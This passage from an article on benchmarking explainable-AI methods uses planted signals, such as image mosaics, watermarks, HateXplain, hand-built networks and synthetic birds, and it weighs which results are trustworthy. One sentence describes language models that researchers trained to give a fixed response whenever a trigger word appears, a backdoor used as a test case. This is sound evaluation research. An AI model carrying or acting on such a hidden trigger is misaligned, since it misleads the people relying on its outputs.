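| HateXplain, separate words | SAIF | 4.6 | 2.7 | 21.6 | 22.6 |
| | Accuracy | 51.6 | 54.3 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| HateXplain, mixed words | SAIF | 9.2 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 19.2 |
| | Accuracy | 49.6 | 49.8 | 49.0 | 44.7 |
| COCO | SAIF | 23.2 | 11.1 | 24.2 | – |
| | BLEU-4 | 20.9 | 10.4 | 20.4 | – |

All figures except BLEU-4 are percentages. BLEU-4 scores a caption by the short runs of words it shares with human-written captions. The SAIF figures for COCO use the lower threshold of 0.3, so they are not comparable with the others.

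Some findings from CIFAR-10 carried over. A hard second stage gave a higher SAIF than soft attention in all three comparisons, by 17.0, 15.4 and 1.0 points. Marginal likelihood had the highest SAIF with separate words, as it did on CIFAR-10, but came third with mixed words, where the hybrid method came first. Hard attention, which had almost completely failed on mosaics of twenty photographs, was only 1.2 points behind the best method.

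SAIF was also much lower on the texts than on the mosaics. With separate words and marginal likelihood, about 41 per cent of the correctly labelled texts met both SAIF conditions, compared with 80 per cent of the correctly labelled five-photograph CIFAR-10 mosaics. Poor attention is only one possible reason. A model that is right about half the time may rarely give the true class a score above 0.8. The model may also have used words that the annotators did not mark. It is unclear what attention should highlight in a normal text, whereas the correct segment of a mosaic is always known.

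### Facts about the data and facts about the model

Domeniconi and colleagues call the ground truth for explanations in real datasets "fundamentally ill-defined", because the correct explanation depends on what the model has learned, which nobody knows in advance. Planting a signal solves only part of this problem. Researchers know where the plane is in a mosaic, but an explanation has to describe how the model uses the data. Many models can fit the same data equally well (the Rashomon effect), and they may not all use the plane in the same way.

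Akhavan Rahnama (2023) explains in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that if an explanation misses a feature the benchmark's designers made important, either the explanation is wrong or the model did not use the feature, and the test cannot show which. In one of the paper's examples, the data form clusters of points in a plane. According to the designers' ground truth, the horizontal coordinate does not matter for one cluster. But a neural network trained on the data used that coordinate to separate the cluster from its neighbour, so the benchmark would penalise an explanation that described the network correctly.

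Attention weights are part of the model, so a low weight on the foreground can't come from an error in a separate explanation tool. The heatmap can still mislead if the model used the foreground through another position. If the model labelled this input without the foreground, the low weight is correct.

The same problem has come up in research on graph neural networks, which classify networks of nodes and links, such as molecules. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes how a model can predict one class by default and switch only when it detects the pattern planted in the other class. The model then never uses the pattern planted in the default class, much as with class B in the earlier example with segments of +1, −1 and 0.

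Some data also have several valid explanations. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, give the example of molecules that cause mutations, where a carbon ring with either of two chemical groups is a valid reason for the label. They compare an explanation with every valid answer and keep the best match. This avoids penalizing a correct explanation, but an explanation that highlights one group still gets full marks if the model relied on the other.

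### How far the accuracy ceiling helps

Zhou and colleagues partly solve the blame problem. When they assign the labels at random before planting the signal, high accuracy shows that the model uses the signal, because the labels can't be predicted without it. This is the main advantage of their design over those that only make a signal available.

The argument is weaker when the original content still predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues trained 120 networks on bird photographs, keeping between 50 and 100 per cent of the original labels. All were more than 95 per cent accurate. Only one combination, SHAP heatmaps with watermarks, clearly attributed less to the planted signal as more original labels were kept, in line with the Shapley value. But even a heatmap within the range that the Shapley value permits could be wrong. When all the original labels are kept, the planted signal's share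 can be anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent, and the data don't determine which share is right for a given network.

The ceiling also applies to the dataset as a whole. It doesn't show which inputs the model labelled from the presence of a watermark and which from its absence, or which positions a deep network passed the information through. And it can't help with natural signals, because assigning labels to X-rays at random would destroy the link between tumours and labels that a radiologist wants to know about.

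### Models built by hand

Another solution is to choose the model as well as the data. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) pair artificial datasets with small neural networks whose weights they set themselves. They know exactly how each network reaches its output, so if an explanation method gives the wrong answer, the error comes from the method.

This exposed a software bug. In one test, some features had no effect on the network's class probabilities, so a good method should have given them no importance. DeepLIFT, a widely used method, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a popular software library that applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. After they corrected it, the error was zero. If the network had been trained, they could easily have attributed the error to the network instead of the library.

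But a hand-built network may not work like a trained one, even if it computes the same function. In another test, one feature could cancel the effect of another, as a recent dose of fever medicine makes a normal temperature less reassuring. Integrated Gradients had a larger error than a method based on Shapley values on the hand-built network (0.175 versus 0.055), but a slightly smaller error on trained networks (0.060 versus 0.068). Lee and colleagues suspect that their hand-built network cancels features in a way that reduces gradients to zero, whereas training spreads the cancellation over many neurons.

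For larger models they had to return to training, which again made it unclear whether to blame the model or the heatmap method. They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on images of shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, with every combination equally common. Three heatmap methods put about 95 per cent of the importance on the object in the convolutional networks, but only about 70 per cent in the transformers. The transformers were 82 per cent accurate, so the backgrounds may have affected their predictions, or the heatmaps may have been less reliable for them, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

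It is also possible to keep real photographs and replace only the model. *ShapBPT* (2026) does this with 574 photographs in which people had outlined the object. Its ideal model simply outputs the share of the object's pixels that are visible:

ν(S) = |S ∩ G| / |G|

S is the set of visible pixels and G is the set of object pixels. The outline is now the correct answer by definition. But this model has no attention weights to test, and methods that need access to a neural network's internals cannot run on it.

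Even with a transparent model, researchers have to define importance. Akhavan Rahnama discusses two definitions for linear models, which are a feature's weight and that weight multiplied by the feature's value. If a model computes 2a − b, the first definition always ranks a above b. For an input with a = 1 and b = 5, the second gives them 2 and −5, so it ranks b higher by absolute value.

A hand-built attention model is most useful as a counterexample. One example is the model that put all its attention on "fine" in the four-word review, even though the article decided the label. It proves that such a failure is possible, but doesn't show how often training produces it.

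### Measuring importance in the trained model

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, let the model learn freely and then measure what it uses. If f(x) is the model's score for an input x, the importance of part j is

g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues started from an existing collection of computer-generated birds made of six parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. The collection includes birds with missing parts, so a model trained on it has seen such birds before. They converted the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, and each silhouette to a time series by measuring the distance from its centre to successive points on its outline. Removing the wings from the picture changes the corresponding stretch of the series. They also built a tabular dataset with three features,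 where "removing" a feature means lowering it by one of 100 steps.

The reference answer comes from the trained model's own responses, so it is available even when the model performs poorly. The time series model had an F1 score of only 0.63, which would be too low to support an argument based on accuracy. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, the best explanation methods scored 0.38 on the silhouettes, 0.52 on the time series and 0.98 on the table.

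The last result is less impressive than it looks, because the winning method was the gradient, and lowering a feature by a hundredth of its range and recording the change is almost the same as calculating the gradient. The other methods may have scored lower partly because they define importance differently. Removing one part at a time also fails when parts can replace each other. If a model can recognise a bird from either its beak or its tail, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero.

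Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did not test attention, but their approach would be easy to apply to mosaics. One could replace a segment with another background segment and record how the output changes, much as researchers disable attention heads in deep networks. In the example with segments of +1, −1 and 0, the output for a class B mosaic barely changes when either the −1 or one of the 0s is replaced with another 0. By this measure, no single segment matters, which an attention vector cannot represent because its weights must sum to one.

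### What planted designs assume

The mosaic task assumes that one foreground segment decides the label, which Pandey and colleagues consider unrealistic for real data. For example, a text may count as hate speech only because it combines an insult with the name of a group. Designers can address this by planting two signals and a rule that combines them, as some of the digit tasks did, and checking whether attention highlights both. But they have to invent that rule, whereas an explanation of real hate speech is supposed to reveal, among other things, how the evidence combines.

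The second assumption is that **background segments are independent** of each other and of the label. In a real photograph, neighbouring patches show parts of the same scene. A better dataset could take all nine patches from one photograph and replace one with a foreground patch. The background would be coherent and still carry no information about the label, although the foreground patch might stand out because its edges do not match.

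Links between the background and the label are harder to include. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that some bird species appear almost only in front of trees, so a model may use the trees, the bird or both. A benchmark with such a link is more realistic but no longer has a single correct answer. When Lee and colleagues made some objects more common on particular backgrounds, the share of importance assigned to the object in their convolutional networks fell from about 95 to about 52 per cent. The share should have fallen, but nobody knows by how much.

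Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, show that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose. Someone refused a loan needs an explanation that is "true to the model" and ignores features the model did not use. A researcher studying how patients respond to a drug may prefer one that is "true to the data", which can credit a correlated feature even if the model ignored it. The paper's artificial datasets have adjustable correlations and can imitate real tabular data, so a designer can find out how much correlation a method tolerates.

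Mosaics also have **known segment boundaries**, but real objects do not fit neatly into patches. In the captioning model, each of the 196 patches corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels. An object of 32 × 32 pixels fills exactly four squares when aligned with the grid. Shifted by a few pixels in both directions, it touches nine squares and completely fills only one. The assumption that objects align with patches is the easiest to repair. Designers can place objects without regard to the grid, record every pixel they change, and compare each patch's attention with the share of the patch that the object covers. COCO's bounding boxes add a further error because they include background around the object.

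Finally, many planted cues look like artefacts. Watermarks and swapped articles have sharp edges or fixed forms, unlike a faint tumour or an insulting tone. Zhou and colleagues tested whether visibility matters by training 100 networks with artefacts of different strengths, such as watermarks in different font sizes. Only SHAP heatmaps of watermarks improved consistently as the artefact became more visible. That improvement would be of little help in a hospital, because people most need explanations for cues they cannot easily see.

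Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to produce more realistic cues, such as an object painted into a scene or a phrase rewritten by a language model. But the record of where the signal is could become less exact, because a generative model may also make small changes elsewhere in the picture or text. Designers would have to compare the original and edited versions and count every changed pixel or word as part of the effective region.

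### Why failures count for more than successes

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that an accurate text classifier's attention always shows which words decided the label. The beer-review experiments of Zhou and colleagues provide eleven. All eleven classifiers needed the articles to predict the label accurately, but the mean and standard deviation given earlier imply that the articles received at most about 18 per cent of the attention in each.

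The developer could answer that real reviews are different. That may be true, but it narrows the claim, and the developer has to say which difference makes attention reliable. If real cues are said to be longer phrases, for example, researchers can plant longer phrases to test whether that makes attention reliable.

A success does not prove a general claim, because the claim could still fail with another model, cue or input length. Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explanation methods for graph neural networks and found that they described the models more faithfully on artificial graphs than on real ones. The methods' average unfaithfulness was also about 60 per cent lower when the planted pattern was a triangle than when it was a larger, house-shaped one. A benchmark that planted only triangles would have made all the methods look more faithful than they were.

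Successes do not always carry over from one planted dataset to another either. In the tests by Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, the gradient scored 0.98 on the table but 0.38 on the silhouettes. In *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026) reviewed sixteen ways of building image benchmarks with a known answer, which researchers had used to test 32 explanation methods. They found a "concerning lack of consensus" on the most effective ways to evaluate explanations. They also consider it superfluous to test models that are transparent by design. The mosaic results are a reason to disagree, at least when the transparency comes from attention. An FCAM's attention weights are built into the model, but the highest weight was on the wrong photograph in a fifth of the CIFAR-SDC mosaics.

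A result is more convincing when it recurs in benchmarks with different designs. Average Drop agreed least with the known answer on the shapes of Domeniconi and colleagues, and it also came last on the computer-generated birds, where the reference answer came from removing parts. This result is therefore unlikely to be due to a peculiarity of the shapes, though it may not hold on real data.

The asymmetry applies to general claims, not to rankings. If method A beats method B on planted data, that neither proves nor refutes that A will beat B on real data. The order of some methods changed on both the CT scans and HateXplain.

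### Rehearsing on a model with a known cue

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before developers use an explanation method on their actual model. Developers first train a model that is certain to use a particular feature, then check that the method highlights it. The hospital from the X-ray example could take its own images, assign the labels at random and add a timestamp to one class. It would then train the same type of network it plans to use and look at the heatmaps. If they do not show the timestamp in a network that depends on it, the hospital cannot take the absence of a bright corner in the real network's heatmaps as evidence that the network ignores the corner.

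Testing a method on a planted cue is more useful if the cue is about as faint as the ones the developers are worried about and the model relies on it about as strongly. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, and one version responded more reliably than the other. A method that removes one word at a time scored 1.000 at finding the trigger in the more reliable version and 0.078 in the other. A developer who tested the method only on the more reliable version would have greatly overestimated it.

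Attention should be tested on planted data more times than a heatmap method with a fixed formula. Gradients are calculated the same way in every network, but each network learns its own attention weights, and the network tested on planted data is not the one developers will use. A single test can therefore mislead. For example, one beer-review model had almost perfect attention, and it would have misled developers if they had tested only that model.
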